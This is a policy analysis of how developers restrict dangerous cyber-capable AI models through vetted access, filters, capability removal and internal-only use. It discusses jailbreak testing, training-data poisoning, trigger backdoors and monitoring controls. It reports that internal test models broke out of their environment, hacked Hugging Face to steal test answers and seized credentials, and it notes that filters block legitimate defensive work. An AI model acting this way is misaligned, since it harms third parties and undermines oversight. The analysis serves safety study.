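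None of these figures shows how much vetted users gained from having the restricted model instead of a public one. Security Boulevard reports that the security startup Aisle gave small open-weight models the code containing the flaws Anthropic had advertised, and the models recovered much of the same analysis. This was an easier task because Aisle had already isolated the relevant code. Another startup, Vidoc, reported similar results from scanning open-source software with public models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Both startups sell AI security tools, so they have an interest in showing that customers can do without Mythos. But Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best public model before Mythos Preview, had found about 500 unknown flaws in open-source projects, far fewer than Mythos Preview. Although the published results do not measure it, the restricted model probably gave its users a real advantage,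 particularly in searching large amounts of code and writing exploits.

### The unauthorised access to Mythos Preview

Later in April, Bloomberg reported that a small group outside the programme had used Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. According to Security Boulevard's account of the story, the users belonged to an online forum whose members look for information about unreleased AI models, and they gained access to Mythos through a third-party vendor. One member told Bloomberg that the group wanted to try new models and was not interested in "wreaking havoc".

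Anthropic said it was investigating the claim and had found no sign that the group's activities had affected its own systems. The public has only the group's word for its motives. The reports describe no attack carried out with the model. They concern use of the model rather than theft of its weights, so Anthropic could still cut off the group's access, which would have been impossible if the group had copied the weights.

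The incident is nevertheless serious evidence against relying on a partner list alone. Anthropic had chosen the organisations carefully, yet curious outsiders got in on the first day through one of its suppliers. A developer therefore has to secure everyone who can reach the model, including suppliers who never apply to use it. A state attempting the same intrusion would have had more resources than this group and would not have told a journalist about it.

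### More partners, more ways in

Every partner adds staff, computers and passwords that an attacker can target. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker has a 1% chance of getting into any one partner's account in a given year, and that these risks are independent. The chance of getting into at least one account is then about 11% with 12 partners, 39% with 50 and 87% with 200. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will eventually need access to the most advanced security tools. At that scale, attackers will almost certainly get into some approved accounts, and the damage will depend on what those accounts allow and how quickly the developer notices.

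Both companies have made stolen credentials harder to use. Anthropic bars API keys in its two higher tiers. In the lowest tier, keys expire within seven days, and Anthropic will bar them there too from December 15. In the criminal case described earlier, hackers used a single stolen key for about three weeks, so the seven-day limit alone would have cut it off much sooner. OpenAI accepts API requests for GPT-6 Cyber only from network addresses on an approved list.

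These measures help less against an employee who has permission to use the model. Anthropic requires background checks in its higher tiers, but relies on organisations to attest that they have the required controls. A firm can also pass every check and still use the model carelessly. Kale argues in *The waitlist is not the control* (2026) that a vendor's decision to admit a company does not show that the company is ready. OpenAI recommends that members run these models in isolated environments, without access to the open internet or sensitive systems, but leaves members to set up those environments.

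Partners also hold information that may be as useful to an attacker as the model. As of May 22, open-source projects had not confirmed fixes for about 1,500 of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Someone who stole the reports could attack those projects without using Mythos. ERP Today's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing into Critical Infrastructure* warns that the programme could create a large store of flaws that becomes a target.

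Limiting access to vetted users does fairly little to protect the weights. A small group of customers produces less outgoing text, which makes a cap on outgoing data more useful. But Anthropic offered Mythos Preview through the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds as well as its own API, so the weights still had to run outside a single closed facility. Since Mythos 5, Anthropic has also sold the same underlying model to the public as Fable, with stronger safeguards, so a thief who took the weights from the public service would have the vetted model too.

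### Who chooses the defenders

Vetted access gives Anthropic and OpenAI considerable power over the security industry. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Security firms used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, but now they also compete on access to models. Axios adds that selective access lets the AI companies earn money from their most powerful models while keeping the most dangerous abilities away from attackers. A company that both judges the danger and sells the product may favour large customers, even if it means to be fair.

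The first selections were also hard for outsiders to examine. Anthropic named its launch partners, but Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that the company declined to name the organisations it added in June. A security firm that Anthropic had left out could not tell whether its competitors were among them.

Organisations with little money for security may lose the most. Just Security expects many of them to move to cloud services run by the few large companies with early access to the best models. The move might improve their security, but they would depend on those companies, and a failure at one company would affect more people. Just Security also reports that European allies felt sidelined and questioned why a private American company was making decisions so important to their national security. The June expansion partly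 addressed their concerns. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency were among those given access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

An organisation can benefit from a restricted model without having access to it. If Microsoft uses Mythos to fix security flaws in Windows, every hospital that runs a supported version and installs the update is safer. This is a good reason to give access first to the makers of widely used software. Doing so does not help a hospital whose old equipment no longer receives updates, or a small company that wrote its own software.

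Anthropic accepts that it cannot limit access to a short list of vetted users forever, and its most promising answer is to give defenders the model's results without giving them the model. Anthropic explains in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that a customer who can only receive a patch or a security alert has much less opportunity for misuse than one who can type instructions. Its business customers can now have Mythos scan their code and suggest repairs in this way, and security companies are building the model into their own products. This approach also reduces the number of people who need vetting.

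Price remains an obstacle for volunteers and small organisations. With Mythos 5.2, a million tokens cost at least $8 for input and $40 for output, down from the $25 and $125 that Mythos Preview cost once the free credits ran out. Anthropic has set aside $35 million in credits for groups that help secure open-source software. These credits are a substantial help to some projects, but Anthropic still decides who receives them.

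While safeguards remain imperfect, somebody has to choose who gets the full model, because releasing it to everyone would also help attackers. But that doesn't justify leaving the choice to the seller. In April Anthropic suggested that an independent body with members from business and government might eventually be the best body to run projects of this kind. By December Anthropic was still deciding admissions itself, with the US government involved in the top tier. It now publishes its criteria and lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days, but they still cannot appeal to an independent body.

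## Public versions with dangerous capabilities blocked

A developer that reserves its full model for vetted users usually sells everyone else a capability-limited version, in which it blocks the dangerous abilities, removes them or never trains them in. Like vetting, this should lower *a*, the share of the harm that is possible through the service. Some ways of limiting a model also reduce what a thief gains from its weights, but the methods Anthropic and OpenAI mainly use do not.

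### Four ways to limit a public model

A developer can leave the model unchanged and add filters that block risky requests or reroute them to a less capable model. The developer can also train the model to refuse, though this leaves most of the ability in its weights. The developer can remove the ability itself by keeping dangerous material out of the training data or deleting the part of the weights that holds the knowledge. Another option is to withhold the strong model and release a weaker one.

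| Method | What it changes | What a thief gets from the public weights | Main cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking or rerouting | Which requests reach the model | The full capability | Filters catch some harmless requests |
| Refusal training | How the model responds | The full capability, after some retraining | The model refuses some harmless requests |
| Removal from the weights | What the model knows | A model without the capability, unless the thief can train it back in | Specialists lose related knowledge |
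| Releasing a weaker model | The whole model | Only the weaker model | Results are worse on most tasks |

Developers often combine these methods. Filters are convenient because a company can adjust them after release without retraining the model, and can switch them off for selected customers.

### One model under two names

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released one model as two products. The public could buy Claude Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, while vetted defenders received Claude Mythos 5, without the safeguards against hacking. The US government soon forced Anthropic to withdraw both for nearly three weeks, after which Fable returned to general sale.

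Separate AI systems called classifiers check Fable's traffic for hacking, biology and chemistry, and attempts to distil the model. If a classifier flags a request, Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model at the time, answers instead, and the user is told. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, adds that Fable gives worse answers to questions about building cutting-edge AI.

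Anthropic reported that more than 95% of sessions were not rerouted, and that in those sessions Fable performed effectively the same as Mythos. Rerouting mainly affects people in a few professions. At launch, Anthropic rerouted most requests about biology and chemistry, so the older model answered most of a biologist's work questions. An Anthropic executive told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative and that the filters might also reroute some legitimate security work.

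Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. It widened the block partly because it worried that well-funded groups might seek help with risky research, and partly because its models had become better at practical science. In one test, Mythos-class models did better than specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a simple virus's outer shell, although Anthropic had not explicitly trained them for the task. That virus is useful for delivering gene therapies, but the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

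Rerouting inconveniences customers less than refusal because they still get a usable answer, but it is only as safe as the model that gives that answer. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) says that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. That may be true of the hardest ones, but the Russian-linked espionage campaign described earlier used only Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Rerouting therefore withholds the new model's added capabilities but still gives customers whatever help the old model can provide.

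Because the filters are separate from each other, Anthropic can make several versions of one model without retraining it. For example, in June it planned to switch off Fable's biology and chemistry filters for vetted biologists but keep the hacking filters on.

In Anthropic's tests, Fable made no progress on cyberattack tasks when nobody tried to get round the hacking filters. One outside partner then sent single harmful requests, some using 30 publicly known *jailbreaks*, which are ways of wording a request to get past a model's safeguards. Fable complied with none of the requests. Anthropic also offered outsiders rewards for finding a universal jailbreak, one that works on many different requests, but nobody found one in more than 1,000 hours of testing.

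The UK's AISI, however, made progress towards a universal jailbreak in what Anthropic called a brief initial testing window. A state's hackers could spend months on the same problem. Anthropic accepts that it probably cannot prevent every universal jailbreak, and aims to make the remaining ones so slow and costly to use that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale. To help detect them, it keeps traffic from both Fable and Mythos for 30 days.

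### What a thief gets from the public copies

Fable and Mythos 5 have the same weights, and Fable's filters are separate from them. Anyone who copied the weights from a server running Fable would have Mythos 5 without even its biology filters, so Anthropic has to protect Fable's weights as strongly as it would protect the restricted model's.

Restricting Mythos to vetted users does little to reduce the number of machines that hold its weights, because that number depends mostly on demand for Fable. Before June, only Anthropic and the Project Glasswing partners used Mythos Preview, so fairly few copies might have been enough, but a popular public product needs far more.

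Suppose, in the earlier model, that the filters work well and *a* is 0.2. If a large public service uses weights that include the dangerous capability, and a state has a 50% chance of stealing them, the expected loss is 0.60*H*. If only a small, closely guarded deployment has the capability, and the state has a 10% chance of stealing those weights, the expected loss falls to 0.28*H*. These numbers are invented and leave out the harm someone could do with a stolen public model that lacked the capability. But the example shows that two companies with equally good filters can face very different risks, depending on whether their public and restricted versions share weights.

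Sharing weights between the public and restricted versions has a large commercial advantage. Anthropic trains one model, and its public customers get almost its full benefit in most sessions. A separate public model would cost more to develop and might be worse at ordinary work. The drawback of sharing is that the weights of a Mythos-class model have to be deployed throughout a mass-market service.

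Refusal training hardly changes this, since a thief can train it away. Developers routinely make versions without it for their own tests. OpenAI, for example, has a "helpful-only" version of Astra, and gave the nonprofit SecureBio a version that answers biology questions without the usual refusals. A thief who stole one of these versions could use it without retraining.

### Astra's public safeguards

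OpenAI sells Astra widely despite its Critical rating. It offered the model to ChatGPT Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise users, and to software developers through its API and Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds. OpenAI relies on several layers of safeguards to keep these customers from using the model's most dangerous hacking abilities.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's main safety document for the model, describes how the layers work. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse forbidden requests, including ones disguised by jailbreaks. A fast classifier also checks whether a conversation concerns hacking or biological and chemical dangers. If it does, a second model reads the conversation, compares it with OpenAI's rules and blocks high-risk answers. For some riskier uses, another classifier monitors the patterns of activity inside Astra while it writes. If the classifier detects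 signs that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the answer until a separate check decides whether to block it.

For customers outside the vetted programme, these filters block large-scale searches for software flaws by AI agents and the chaining of several exploits into one attack. OpenAI also considers that users may split an attack into harmless-looking steps across sessions and accounts. If an account looks risky, Astra refuses a wider range of its requests, the monitors examine more of its history, and OpenAI can suspend or ban it. These measures are weaker against resellers like those that ran thousands of accounts for distillers, because each account may look innocent.

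#### How well they resist attack

Astra refused 91.5% of a fixed set of jailbreak prompts about hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other AI models had written the prompts to defeat earlier OpenAI models, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to Sol. But half the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used in Astra's training, which makes Astra's high score more convincing.

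A refusal rate of 91.5% would not be enough protection on its own. If each prompt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, someone who tried ten would have about a 59% chance of getting past the refusals at least once. But the test left out the filters that customers face, so a prompt that worked in it might still fail against the public service.

OpenAI also tested the whole combination. Known jailbreaks produced no successful exploits on ExploitBench, the test of turning browser flaws into working attacks. Automated searches then found new jailbreaks that got help with developing exploits, and OpenAI added protections against them. One part of this work used an estimated 200,000 hours of computing on graphics chips. OpenAI's testers could read Astra's private reasoning and the company's internal rules, so they could find jailbreaks more easily than a customer could.

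Four outside companies also looked for jailbreaks. To count, a jailbreak had to unlock behaviour that OpenAI meant to block and leave the model able to do the task. None of the companies found one, even though OpenAI told them which layer had stopped each attempt. This is good evidence that an ordinary criminal would struggle to find one, but weaker evidence that an intelligence service with more time would. OpenAI itself thinks that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this type.

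The biology results are less reassuring. SecureBio tested a version of Astra with its safeguards on, using requests that the model should refuse and others that it should answer. Astra refused 82.9% of the harmful requests, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so about one in six still received a substantial answer. SecureBio has noted that such answers can vary considerably in risk, so they may not all have been dangerous. The stricter safeguards also blocked more harmless requests, with Astra allowing 95.3% of them, down from 99%.

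#### The legitimate work they interrupt

Two systems can interrupt a customer's work. One checks for misuse by the user, and the other for *misalignment*, meaning actions by Astra that the user did not ask for, such as deleting data. OpenAI warned before the release that these checks could sometimes slow, pause or stop legitimate tasks. They might affect long-running agents, as well as tasks with no obvious connection to hacking.

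If the misalignment monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user may be able to review the action and continue after a few minutes. A task running through the API stops, so a business that runs Astra unattended overnight could lose the whole job.

Blocking these capabilities harms defenders most. Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would prevent some agencies and businesses from repairing weaknesses while AI-assisted attacks were increasing. In tests described in the system card, OpenAI asked Astra to write proof-of-concept exploits, which defenders use to check whether a flaw is serious enough to fix urgently. Astra completed 2.4% of the tasks with public safeguards and 92% with the looser settings designed for Daybreak Blue, the lower tier of OpenAI's vetted programme.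 For simulated attacks that test a company's defences, the figures were 7.4% and 76.9%.

The same figures show how much ability the public safeguards block. A change of settings raised Astra's success at writing exploits almost fortyfold. But OpenAI chose the tasks to represent useful defensive work, so they measure how much ability an honest customer loses rather than how much a determined attacker could get by jailbreaking the model.

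### Astra without its safeguards

In December, the AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the models on a simulated network, Zero Energy, with their cyber safeguards off. These tests are the best public measure of the capabilities the safeguards have to block. The network's design had gone through a security review, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, succeeded in all 12 of its attempts. The September model, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). AISI put the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run at $168. The quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

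At the median price, $10,000 would pay for about 60 attempts, so cost would hardly slow down anyone who had removed the safeguards or stolen the weights and found the chips to run them. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every attempt, so its safeguards had nothing to block on this test. One generation later, OpenAI's filters were guarding an ability that the model could use every time.

A security team watching for intruders would have made a real attack harder, but the test network had none. A mistake in the setup also gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. The results therefore do not show that Astra could break into a well-defended company. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre nevertheless responded to the results by saying that organisations must reassess their resilience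 now.

Other tests gave different results on how Astra performs against the best defences. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that evaluates the hacking abilities of AI models, concluded that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. But OpenAI's experts watched Astra break into a hardened browser. It took 29 hours to defeat a version that turned out to lack some protections, then another 12 to adapt the attack to the official release. The results may differ partly because OpenAI gave Astra access to the web and let it run up to 64 assistant agents at once, while Irregular kept its tests off the public internet.

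AISI's result is an upper limit on how much capability the safeguards block in this test, because some customers may bypass them. Measuring the actual difference would require repeating the Zero Energy attacks through an ordinary account, with skilled people trying to jailbreak the model. The nearest published comparison is ExploitBench, where Astra scored 100% with Daybreak Blue settings, while known jailbreaks against the public safeguards produced no successful exploits. OpenAI later found new jailbreaks, which shows that the gap can narrow suddenly.

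People can also train other models on the answers that the filters permit. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, found that fine-tuning an open-weight model on a safeguarded model's permitted outputs helped close about 40% of the gap in ability between it and an unrestricted leading model in a hazardous area of chemistry. So *a* can be well above zero even if the filters block every forbidden answer.

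### Taking a capability out of the weights

If the public weights did not contain a dangerous capability, neither a jailbreak nor a theft could release it directly. Researchers have tried to keep such capabilities out of a model by filtering its training data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes a filter that uses a list of suspicious terms to flag documents that may contain knowledge related to biological threats, then a trained classifier to select which of them to discard. The aim is a model that durably lacks this knowledge but remains about as good at everything else.

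Restoring knowledge removed from a model is harder than training the model to stop refusing. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites work in which undoing data filtering took orders of magnitude more computing power for fine-tuning. That could stop a criminal with stolen or downloaded weights, but it would be less of an obstacle to a state that has its own scientists, data and chips.

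Data filtering is awkward for knowledge with both good and bad uses. A paper on how a virus infects cells may help a vaccine researcher as much as a weapons programme. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), which describes a way to remove individual pieces of text instead of whole documents, acknowledges that developers want to control what each user can do with a model, rather than what the model knows. It says filtering is still the safer option while safeguards added after training remain unreliable.

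The same study suggests a way to serve both groups. A developer could train a filtered model for the public, then teach a second copy the missing material for vetted users. This would be reasonably efficient because the developer would not have to start over, although an adversary would still find it quite expensive to teach the public model the same material. Another technique confines the dangerous knowledge to a small part of the weights during training, so that the developer can delete that part before public release and keep a complete copy for trusted users. In both designs, the complete model could run in a much smaller and safer deployment, and the public servers would hold weights without the capability, a protection that Fable and Mythos lack.

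Blocking dangerous capabilities may work better for biology than for hacking. Detailed knowledge of particular pathogens might be fairly easy to separate from the rest of science, but the ability to exploit software grows out of the ability to understand and write code, which is one of the main things customers pay for. Even in biology, a capable model might still work out instructions that have been removed. In Anthropic's virus-shell test, the model did well at a specialised task it had not been explicitly trained for.

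#### Tiered Language Models

A more unusual approach keeps both versions in one file. In *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*, El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026) built Tiered Language Models, which behave like ordinary models unless the user has a secret key. The key is a list of small components in different layers of the network, and swapping them unlocks additional abilities. The key affects about 5% of the weights.

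The rearrangement would ruin a normal model, so the researchers had to prepare the model for it during training. They trained both arrangements on ordinary text, but updated the movable 5% of weights only when training the keyed one. The public arrangement therefore came to depend mainly on the other 95%. The researchers then trained the private ability into the movable weights through the keyed arrangement, while penalising any change in the public model's behaviour. In their experiments, a more efficient variant of this method needed only about 5% more computing power than normal training.

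Researchers tested models with 180 million and 650 million parameters on harmless substitutes for dangerous abilities. With the key, the larger model learned Spanish and followed instructions well, but its public version gained neither ability. The smaller model recalled all 400 invented biographies with the key and none without it.

The researchers then tried to extract the biographies by training the public arrangement on half of them, but this revealed nothing about the other half. An attacker who knew part of the key did no better until they had more than 90% of it. Earlier schemes that put a password in the user's prompt were much weaker, since a few examples were enough to unlock the hidden ability.

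This result is promising, but the test models are very far from frontier models. The public servers in the earlier illustration hold 2 terabytes of weights, or about 1 trillion parameters at two bytes each. That is more than 1,500 times as many as in the larger test model. El Feghali and colleagues warn that larger models might leak private abilities in new ways. They tried only three kinds of attack and did not test an ability as closely tied to general skill as hacking is to programming. They also found that the private training leaves statistical traces that partly reveal which weights are movable.

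The key would also create a new security problem. The researchers calculate that the key for a model with 200 billion parameters would take up only about 540 kilobytes. A cap on outgoing data can slow the theft of several terabytes of weights, but a thief could send out a file this small in an instant. A developer would have to guard it like a cryptographic key and keep it away from the machines that serve the public.

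### Releasing a weaker model

Selling a weaker model avoids most of these technical difficulties. On September 22 OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two cheaper models that it rates High for hacking instead of Critical. Someone who stole their weights would have a dangerous model, but one weaker than Astra. OpenAI gave both models the safeguards it had designed for the previous generation.

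These releases do not make Astra's weights safer, because OpenAI still sells Astra to the public. Releasing a weaker model protects a stronger one only if the developer keeps the stronger one off the market. Anthropic came closer to this between April and June 2026, when ordinary customers had its Opus models and only selected partners could use Mythos Preview. The public went without the new model's improvements in programming and research as well as its hacking skills, which is a large loss if only a small fraction of requests are dangerous. Anthropic kept the restriction for about two months, until it judged Fable's filters good enough to replace it. From then on, its public service ran on weights of the same class as Mythos Preview.

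## Models kept inside the developer

A developer that does not trust its safeguards with a dangerous model can restrict the model to its own staff. Most leading models spend months in internal use while their developers test and refine them, and some are never released. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, predicts that companies will use their most advanced systems internally first.

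### What stays open after the service closes

If a model has no outside customers, a spy cannot open an account and a competitor cannot collect its answers to train another model. In the earlier mathematical model, the share of the harm that is possible through the service (*a*) falls to zero, and only the chance of theft (*w*) remains. The developer no longer needs copies in other companies' clouds to serve customers. A cap on outgoing data also becomes more useful because less text goes out.

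Theft may become more likely, because an unreleased model is a more attractive target. AI Frontiers points out that a country that wants to lead in AI, rather than follow a few months behind, has to steal models before their release.

Staff and contractors can still reach the model, and they make mistakes. In July 2025 a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 internal models at Elon Musk's xAI, according to AI Frontiers. In March 2026 a misconfigured publishing system at Anthropic exposed information about Mythos Preview before the company meant to announce it.

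An intruder might sabotage a model instead of copying it. Developers change their models constantly during training, which gives a saboteur many chances to tamper with them. AI Frontiers cites a 2023 study in which as few as 100 "poisoned" training examples could manipulate a model's output. In 2024 other researchers built models that passed every safety test but misbehaved when given a particular trigger. If a sabotaged model helps to train its successor, the successor may inherit the fault.

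The earlier formula has no term for harm a model causes without a human adversary. An internal model may have fewer safeguards than a public one and more access to the developer's code and training systems. *Closing the AI Security Gap* therefore treats the model as a possible insider threat that might try to copy itself to systems outside the company.

### Protecting the riskiest internal models first

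The same essay proposes "differential security", under which any internal model that poses more risk than the developer's best public model would get at least roughly SL4 protection, the level meant to stop the standard operations of leading state hackers. Starting with a few models would also let a company test the stronger measures before applying them everywhere.

| Kind of internal model | What developers use it for | Why it may need more protection |
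|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure models | AI research, or monitoring other models | They may have access to training systems |
| Helpful-only versions | Safety tests and research | They lack built-in refusals |
| Model organisms | Studying cheating or deception | Researchers have trained harmful tendencies into them |
| Permissive specialist versions | Security work and other work with both good and bad uses | They refuse less, and some are more capable |
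| Maliciously fine-tuned versions | Estimating the worst that an attacker could do with a model | They have extra training on dangerous material |

A developer would first have to list all its internal models, including altered versions of public ones. An automated process would then select those that need full testing, based on what each model can do, which systems it can access and what could happen if it were stolen or misbehaved. Anthropic published an inventory in February 2026, but apparently grouped different versions under one model name. Outsiders could not tell from the inventory how many versions without safeguards the company was running.

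OpenAI already accepts part of the principle. Its 2025 framework requires extra safeguards and security controls during development for models that have reached the Critical level or that the company expects to reach it, "regardless of whether or when they are externally deployed". *Closing the AI Security Gap* considers this unusual among developers' policies but finds two gaps. A research model that nobody plans to release may never go through the tests that would reveal a Critical ability. A model may also be more dangerous than anything on sale without reaching the Critical level.

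OpenAI's rule has an advantage over differential security when the public model is very dangerous. Under OpenAI's rule, a Critical model remains Critical after its release, whereas differential security would make it the baseline for judging OpenAI's other models. Comparing models with that baseline can be misleading when the risk is theft. If a helpful-only copy of Astra were guarded at SL4 while the public copies stayed at SL3, a thief could steal a public copy and would have to do little more than train away its refusals. Differential security is most useful for models with abilities that the public weights do not contain.

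Some of the necessary measures already exist. Anthropic's February report described allowing only approved programs to run, which RAND includes at SL4. It also described limiting outgoing data, but at the network level, while RAND's SL4 requires those limits in hardware.

### The Hugging Face incident

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing them internally. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can find and exploit software flaws on its own. OpenAI was running it on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that it never intended to release. To measure the models' maximum capability, OpenAI had reduced their refusals and switched off the classifiers that block dangerous hacking in its public service.

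The test environment had no direct internet access, but the models found a way to reach it. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, broke into its live systems and took the answers from a database. OpenAI found no sign of a wider aim and described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test. Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the intrusion, and OpenAI's team separately noticed the unusual activity. The models also used exposed login details to get into four accounts on other online services.

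Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the agents also gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure and obtained credentials for several internal systems. Someone trying to steal model weights would want the same access. OpenAI had warned in its framework in 2025 that a model able to get past the company's isolation and monitoring could compromise OpenAI's ability to manage every other risk.

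OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* calls the break-in the most severe activity of its kind that the company has found, and says the internal-only prototype was mainly responsible. OpenAI first treated it as a security problem, but later concluded that the models had resorted to *misaligned* strategies, ones their developers did not want, to solve hard tasks.

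Withholding the prototype from customers did not contain it. In retrospective tests, OpenAI found that the safeguards on its public service at the time would have prevented the incident, so its customers were using better-protected models than its own testers. Releasing the prototype would not necessarily have been safer, since some customers would have tried to get round the safeguards. The danger came from running a very capable model without safeguards. Developers cannot easily avoid this, because they need such tests to learn how dangerous a model is.

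A day before the Hugging Face disclosure, OpenAI had described another pre-release model that left its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). In August, Meta disclosed a similar incident, in which a model it was developing hacked an outside system after an independent testing company set up the test incorrectly, according to Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026).

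*It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) also mentions attacks on government websites in Australia and the United States. It cites a report that the companies were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how many were serious, but it suggests that the Hugging Face break-in was an extreme case of a common failure.

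### The training pause and the new controls

OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the prototype and barred its researchers from using it. It also paused research-cluster work in which frontier models could run code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI then reviewed each kind of work before letting it resume, which it said caused great cost and delay.

The two-week training pause covered reinforcement learning on the newest models intended for release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety concerns. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically, because it had also found that Astra might be Critical. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until August 28.

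OpenAI designed the new controls on the assumption that any single barrier may fail. An attacker or model that breaks through one barrier should still be unable to reach the internet or another internal network. Detectors monitor internal activity and, like those in Astra's public safeguards, pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and whatever reasoning they can read.

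OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after this system finds something concerning. If a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false, and if they can't, they should stop the work. An hour is fairly quick compared with the five hours or more that the Zero Energy attack took, but it may be too slow if the model needs only a few minutes to copy a password or a small file.

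The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it covers. By November OpenAI was monitoring all internal uses that involved tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). The article summarises OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* and reports that the incident showed isolated computing environments alone could not contain highly capable models.

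OpenAI also tried to make the models less likely to break out. It built a simulation of the ExploitGym test with tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to attack those targets in 56% of the tests, and Astra did so in none. This is a large improvement, but the company had trained Astra with a particular focus on respecting security restrictions and modelled the test on an incident it already understood, so Astra might behave differently when faced with a different kind of temptation.

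Anthropic said that its own safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The same article says that every major AI developer had recently reported cyber incidents, which is a reason for some caution about Anthropic's claim.

### Revenue, scrutiny and power

A developer that withholds a model gives up the revenue from selling it. Suppose a service sends out 1 trillion tokens a day, as in the earlier illustration, and charges $40 per million, Anthropic's starting output price for Mythos 5.2. It would earn $40 million a day, or about $2.4 billion in two months. The developer would lose less than that by withholding the model, because many customers would keep paying for the older one, but the loss would grow if a competitor released a better model and those customers left.

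Withholding a model can also be profitable. AI Frontiers argues that as models become capable AI researchers, companies have less reason to sell competitors the tools that speed up the companies' own research. Stix and colleagues also expect companies to withhold some of their best systems, possibly for as long as they use them. Commercial interest and public safety may then both seem to favour secrecy, making it harder to tell which one explains a decision to withhold a model.

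When a developer keeps a model secret, customers, academics and rival companies cannot use it and find its faults. After the break-in, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said that AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret". His company depends on open sharing of models, so he has an interest in this view, but the company had also just been harmed by a model that hardly anyone outside OpenAI could have examined.

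Developers can let outsiders assess a model without releasing it. OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the research group Redwood Research to assess how its models had behaved in the incident. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The programme has rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Assessors with this access can probably learn more than a customer could, but a programme OpenAI set up itself gives the public less assurance than a legal right of inspection would.

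A company could use a private model to build its next model faster, then use that one to move faster still. Stix and colleagues warn of a "winner takes all" race in which one company gains so much power, largely unnoticed, that it could disrupt democratic institutions. They also fear that a company might unknowingly give its research to a *scheming* model, one that secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend.

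In 2025, the acceleration was mostly a forecast. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) reports that in November 2026 METR found Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace, mostly because AI was doing more of the work. The estimate concerns well-specified tasks and compares the recent pace with that from March 2024 to October 2025. METR had access to internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. The public therefore has to take much of the assessment on trust.

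Such a speed-up could concentrate power. Suppose a company is six months ahead of its closest competitor and advances twice as fast. In a year it will make two years' progress at the competitor's pace, and its lead will grow from six months to eighteen. This assumes that the competitor has no comparable AI. Anthropic sells many of its models, and others learn from them, so METR's finding does not show that Anthropic is extending its lead this way. The example better fits a company that keeps its best research model to itself.

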